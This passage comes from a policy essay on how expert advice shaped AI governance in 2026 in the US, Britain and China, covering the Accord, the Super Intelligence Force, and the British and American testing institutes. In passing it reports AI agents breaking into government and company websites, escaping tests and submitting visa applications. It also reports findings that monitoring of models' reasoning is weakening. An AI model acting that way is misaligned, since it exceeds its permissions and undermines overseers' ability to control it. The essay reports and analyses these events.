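About 96 per cent of the staff at these companies had not signed. This figure may understate support, because the count came within a day of publication and LinkedIn's totals include people in sales, law and other non-research jobs. The share who signed was clearly much higher among senior scientists. It also varied a lot between companies, and thezvi noted that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

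thezvi thought the wording made so many signatures possible, because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was necessary now or agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the signers had conceded too much to get this broad support. He complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacked company to human extinction.

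Soares's complaint matters for influence as well as honesty, because officials can respond to a vague request with something small and say they have met it. But a blunter statement would probably have lost some of the chief scientists, whose names were the main reason for officials to read it.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, having previously asked only for the option of one. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that OpenAI's agents had done little damage only because they weren't capable enough, and he feared that a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

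Amodei acknowledged that people had proposed a pause in 2023, and said it had made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to go on training models but to take enough time to make each one safe. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
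2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The second step ran into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. The law exists to stop companies from keeping prices high by making less, but an agreement to release better models more slowly looks similar. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of an antitrust case could also discourage companies from milder cooperation, such as joint safety tests and sharing information. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government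 support.

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the next day. He told reporters that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, refused to support antitrust protection for the companies.

There is good reason to be wary of such protection, because a joint slowdown could spare the leading companies an expensive race, and Anthropic was arguably in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection is a reason for the government to supervise an agreement on pace, which is closer to what Amodei wanted than to what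 Trump and Sacks wanted.

### The lunch and the Accord

More incidents followed. In late September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to get into an Australian government website and had accessed the sites of three US federal agencies. On 28 September it cancelled the release of its latest model.

The next day Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the main technology companies. The 31 guests included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Members of Congress were calling for stronger oversight, and voters were pressing them to slow AI down, but Trump emphasised self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance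 also praised the policy of working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

The result was a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk signed it. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but declined to sign. The accord set no deadlines or penalties. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

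Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government, but the order did not limit the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of a new era.

The Accord did include something Anthropic wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. He is not a neutral judge of his own success, but the idea went from his essay to a document the president backed in 17 days, which is unusually quick. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

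### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and named four officials to lead it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chairman. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. None of the four is an AI researcher. Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

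The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no budget or legal powers of its own, but its leaders have powers in their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests. It was also investigating METR, the non-profit that Amodei had named as an example of an outside evaluator. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, so Ferguson could help protect a joint slowdown or sue to stop it.

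The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents. Michael, whose department had tried to blacklist Anthropic that spring, was to build a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. According to a White House account, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

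The task force also asked PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The tests in Trump's June order had covered only hacking, but the White House now also wanted advice on whether companies could control their own models.

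PCAST had not published the report by early December. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion article reposted on 3 December, still described the Force's wider assessment as unfinished.

### Who advises the president on AI risk

PCAST is today's counterpart to PSAC, the committee of scientists that advised Eisenhower on the test ban, but its members are very different. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members, appointed in March, and two co-chairs, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counts at least nine billionaires among the 13 and only one university researcher, John Martinis, a physicist known for his work on quantum computers.

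The other members include Zuckerberg, Huang, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Goldman (2026) points out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump left out Musk and Altman. He also didn't appoint Amodei or anyone known mainly for AI safety research. The council can have up to 24 members, so Trump could still add some.

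The council is more technical than a count of its university researchers suggests. Su has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and Bob Mumgaard, who runs a fusion company, has one in physics. The bigger problem is that many members would lose money if the government slowed AI down. Huang's and Su's companies sell AI chips, Ellison's rents out computing power, and Zuckerberg and Brin have large stakes in companies that build frontier models. PSAC was useful to Eisenhower partly because it had no weapons budget to protect.

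The staff who signed the July statement have interests similar to those of PCAST's members, but their advice is more credible because following it could cost them money. A PCAST recommendation for strict limits would be convincing for the same reason. If PCAST's members find that the risks are manageable without new rules, it will be hard to tell whether the evidence or their own interests persuaded them.

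### The government's own testers

The government has its own experts on frontier models, at a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 the institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before release. Saleem describes this in *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* as the government gaining early access.

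In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing models, and it became more important after Mythos. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with it, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. By November it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

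The centre's resources did not grow with its work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also run the centre. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had urged the government to give the centre more money.

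Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

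The history of PSAC partly supports both views. Its scientists had more influence after they moved into the White House in 1957, where they could tell Eisenhower what the Atomic Energy Commission had left out. But they had a chairman the president knew and trusted, while the centre has no permanent head to speak for it. An informal arrangement is also easy to end, and if the centre no longer publishes its results, officials could ignore them without Congress or the public finding out.

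### The administration's case

Trump's main argument is about China. He said in September that the United States leads in AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the country would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

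This argument doesn't count against the July statement, whose signers agreed that no country would slow down alone and therefore wanted tools for an international slowdown. It has more force against Amodei's September plan. He said that companies could slow down without giving up the American lead, but he also hoped to gain a year or two by doing so. If Chinese companies are less than a year behind and don't slow down too, a delay that long would erase the lead. To prevent this, Amodei wanted to keep the export controls on chips, which should slow China as well, and seek an agreement with Beijing. Whether that would be enough depends on how well the controls work, and Trump had been loosening them.

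The administration's other argument is about growth. Axios estimated in July that about 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and that a third of American wealth was in those shares. A slowdown that frightened investors could hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI. But a serious accident could frighten investors too, and considering growth alone isn't enough to decide how much risk to accept.

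Self-regulation also has defenders outside the administration. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that it can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require government involvement. The administration has not said how it will check that companies follow the Accord.

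### Influence or containment

A government can respond to experts by doing part of what they ask, or by giving them a hearing to avoid doing more. The autumn measures of 2026 look like a mixture of the two. The Franck committee of 1945 was closer to the second. The Chicago laboratory's director set it up partly to calm a row, and its report changed nothing.

| What company leaders and staff asked for | What the government had done by early December |
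|---|---|
| Mandatory tests for four dangers (June) | Kept tests voluntary, and asked PCAST to study a wider range of risks |
| International work on tools to pace AI (July) | Set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| Outside evaluators in every frontier company, required by governments (September) | Backed similar steps in the Accord, without penalties |
| Support for joint limits on the pace of progress (September) | Trump rejected a slowdown |
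| A law on testing, evaluators and speed limits (November) | No law |

The measures that might have slowed companies down stalled, and only those that placed little burden on companies moved forward. The experts may have had little influence even on some of these. The government would probably have wanted a system for reporting incidents anyway after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies and reached federal websites. The same incidents could explain why the Force asked PCAST about control of models. The best evidence of the experts' influence is the provision on outside evaluators, which resembled a specific proposal Amodei had just published.

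The hotline is harder to judge. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed on it during Xi's state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed it. It could be a first step towards the kind of cooperation the July signers wanted. But the hotline is for the two governments to report accidents to each other, not to agree on a pace, and Trump had rejected international regulation of AI the same month.

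The antitrust question is the strongest evidence for containment. The Justice Department has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge an agreement they are planning. Using it would not require a new law, commit the government to a slowdown or give China anything. An administration that wanted to keep a slowdown possible could at least have offered to use the procedure. Sacks's refusal suggests that he objected to the slowdown itself and not just to its drawbacks.

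Trump had said openly that he didn't want a slowdown, and the Accord, the Force and the hotline are all consistent with that. The companies also knew when they signed the Accord that it had no penalties, so it would be wrong to call the measures a deliberate trick. Amodei accepted what was offered and then, in November, asked for a law with rules on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of automated AI research. He addressed that request as much to Congress, where Szilard's generation had won its first victory, as to the president.

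## AI advice inside the British and Chinese governments

Most of the American experts who asked for limits on AI in 2026 worked for AI companies. In Britain, some AI experts work for the government, which began hiring AI safety researchers in 2023. Chinese leaders also consult scientists about AI, but hardly any of their advice becomes public.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just written a newspaper essay calling on AI companies to slow down. That November, when Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

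Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the science department and has no regulatory powers. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is about eight times that of the US testing centre. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and with attracting good people to government for less than companies would pay them. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

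Until recently the institute also had an unusually direct route to the prime minister, because Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The announcement named no successor as adviser.

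### What the institute has influenced

The institute's clearest achievement is testing frontier models before release. In early 2023 few governments employed anyone who could test such a model, and companies had no obligation to allow it. The leading companies have since let the institute test many of their models early. Without the institute, the companies might still have looked for the same dangers, but ministers would have had only the companies' word for the results.

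Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but there was still no such law by early December 2026. The AI Security Institute hasn't publicly asked for a law, so the lack of one doesn't show that ministers rejected its advice. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help the industry improve its own practice. British civil servants can't campaign in public as the American company staff did, so outsiders may never find out whether the institute's directors privately want a law.

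### Seventeen days without new models

No law obliges companies to share their models, so the institute depends on their goodwill. It also depends on the US government's goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said this was "because they're American companies".

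Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. Less than two weeks before the White House's request became public, Amodei had promised outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic may have had little choice, given how the government had treated it that spring and summer, but the episode shows that a voluntary promise gives evaluators little assurance when a government wants the company to do otherwise.

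The White House dropped the request after 17 days, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if Washington told a company not to give that access, the company might comply and delay its British release. Companies may also show more to a partner than to a regulator that can fine them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to turn Inspect, its free testing software, into a standard tool for the industry, and to consider research on how to verify what AI developers are doing. Some of this would require ministers to widen the institute's remit.

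Early access also comes too late for some dangers. The AI Security Institute pointed out in October that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. One of the OpenAI models behind July's break-in at Hugging Face was still unreleased, so a review scheduled just before its release wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

### Whether the new name narrowed its work

When the institute changed its name, ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that this left out harms AI was already causing. Hogarth replied that security had been the focus from the start. This seems to describe the institute's research fairly, but it doesn't answer critics who wanted the government to test frontier models for bias.

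The narrower remit still allowed work on loss of control, the danger that most worries many AI safety researchers. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that several properties that make this possible were weakening. It drew partly on tests of models before release, and mentioned that one recent case of an AI agent misbehaving had happened during the institute's own testing.

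### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that countries must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He thought that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

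- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also created a Cabinet committee, which he will chair, to promote AI and manage its risks. The announcement included a bill on cyber security but none on AI models. So the third part of the compact calls for other countries to support independent checks that Britain hasn't yet made compulsory at home.

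The announcement names only two kinds of adviser, the institute and the heads of AI companies. On 28 November, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman. The institute's directors briefed him in a letter, and he asked them to publish it (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

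*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as writing in their letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also described today's safety methods as having "significant limitations".

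Some of their evidence came from the companies. To show how much AI research AI was already doing, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. The British government's own experts can test a model, but they have to rely on a company's own account of how it builds the next one.

Burnham promised to work towards international standards in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, before the letter, so the letter can't have given him the idea. He may have got it from the institute earlier, since Leung was still his adviser then. He said that conversations with the institute and company leaders prompted his warning about AI that improves itself. Those conversations probably influenced what he said about the danger more than they influenced his decision to seek an agreement.

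There were other reasons to speak up that week. Hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested they had used AI. Britain would also lose less than the United States from limits on frontier models, because Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company, and the other leading developers are American or Chinese. A British prime minister can therefore gain a leading role in the talks by proposing limits, while giving up little.

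### Chinese experts with access to the leadership

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is probably the most eminent Chinese scientist to have warned about extreme risks from AI. He has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In 2024 he and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, co-wrote an article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and other Western researchers that urged governments to prepare for dangers including loss of control over AI.

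In June 2024, Xi Jinping replied to a letter from Yao. The published reply praised Yao's 20 years of teaching and research in China and encouraged him to train more talented people. It shows that Xi respects Yao but not what Yao has advised, though it is often taken as a sign that Xi listens to him about AI safety. Xue has a more ordinary channel, as chairman of a national committee of experts on AI governance that the science ministry helped to set up in 2019.

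The Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, regularly invites scholars to lecture it. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke about AI in October 2018, as did Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. After the second session, state media reported that Xi had called for better laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The reports mentioned that Zheng had made suggestions but did not describe them, so they don't show whether Xi took his list from Zheng or officials had written it beforehand.

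China has also created new bodies for AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories, whereas the British institute has its own large testing staff. Its supporters include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who serves as a well-connected sponsor for the scientists. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026, deals with development and international rules as well as safety.

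China is stricter than Britain in one respect, since it generally requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. But these assessments have mostly focused on forbidden content, so they are not evidence that officials share Yao's fears.

### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

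*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

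Sheehan seems right about how prominent the language was. Qiushi's editors are unlikely to have printed such a warning against the leadership's wishes, and they repeated it on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version on the journal's website. It is much harder to say that the warning reflects a new policy, because it takes up one sentence of a long essay that also discusses deepfakes, attacks on power grids, inequality between countries and American export controls.

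Qing Yuan also repeated existing remedies, recommending the four measures Xi had listed after the Politburo session in April 2025: laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The essay suggested that cooperation between countries start with less sensitive subjects than AI, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, so Qing Yuan probably did not expect people to lose control of AI soon.

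Qing Yuan quoted Xi and named no scientist. An earlier commentary on Qiushi's website, written after the attack on Hugging Face, cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI completely (钟言, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*; Zhong Yan, on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control). It also cited Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated, but no Chinese scientist. Zhong Yan blamed the attack on America's lack of attention to safety and firmly rejected giving up AI development. Western warnings were useful for that argument whether or not they had changed anyone's mind in Beijing.

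Official Chinese comments have also varied. In September, when Amodei was calling for a slowdown, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist thought Beijing was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. Two months later, Qiushi published concerns much like Amodei's. The leadership may have changed its view, or officials may have objected to a slowdown led by American companies but not to the idea that AI is dangerous, but no public evidence settles the question.

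### Reading the two governments

Researchers can partly trace the influence of advice in the British case. They can arrange Burnham's September promise, the institute's letter and his speech by date, and compare the wording. But the evidence is incomplete, because Burnham chose to publish a letter that supported him, and a prime minister who disliked the institute's advice could keep it private. In the Chinese case, outsiders can see who gave a lecture and what Xi said afterwards, but not whether the lecture influenced what he said.

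Public statements can also mislead. When Gorbachev publicly dismissed missile defence in September 1985, his government had already approved a programme of its own. Anyone relying on that autumn's official texts would have thought the government had sided with the sceptical scientists. Qiushi's warning could mislead in the same way, or it could understate what Chinese leaders believe.

Even direct talks between leaders have revealed little. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting was short and added few details, according to jacquesthibs.

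If Evangelista's argument about centralised states applies to China, Xi could act quickly once persuaded, and his actions would be better evidence than essays of whose advice he takes. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the process Qing Yuan warned about. A rule limiting such training would suggest that scientists like Yao, or someone who agrees with them, had persuaded Xi.
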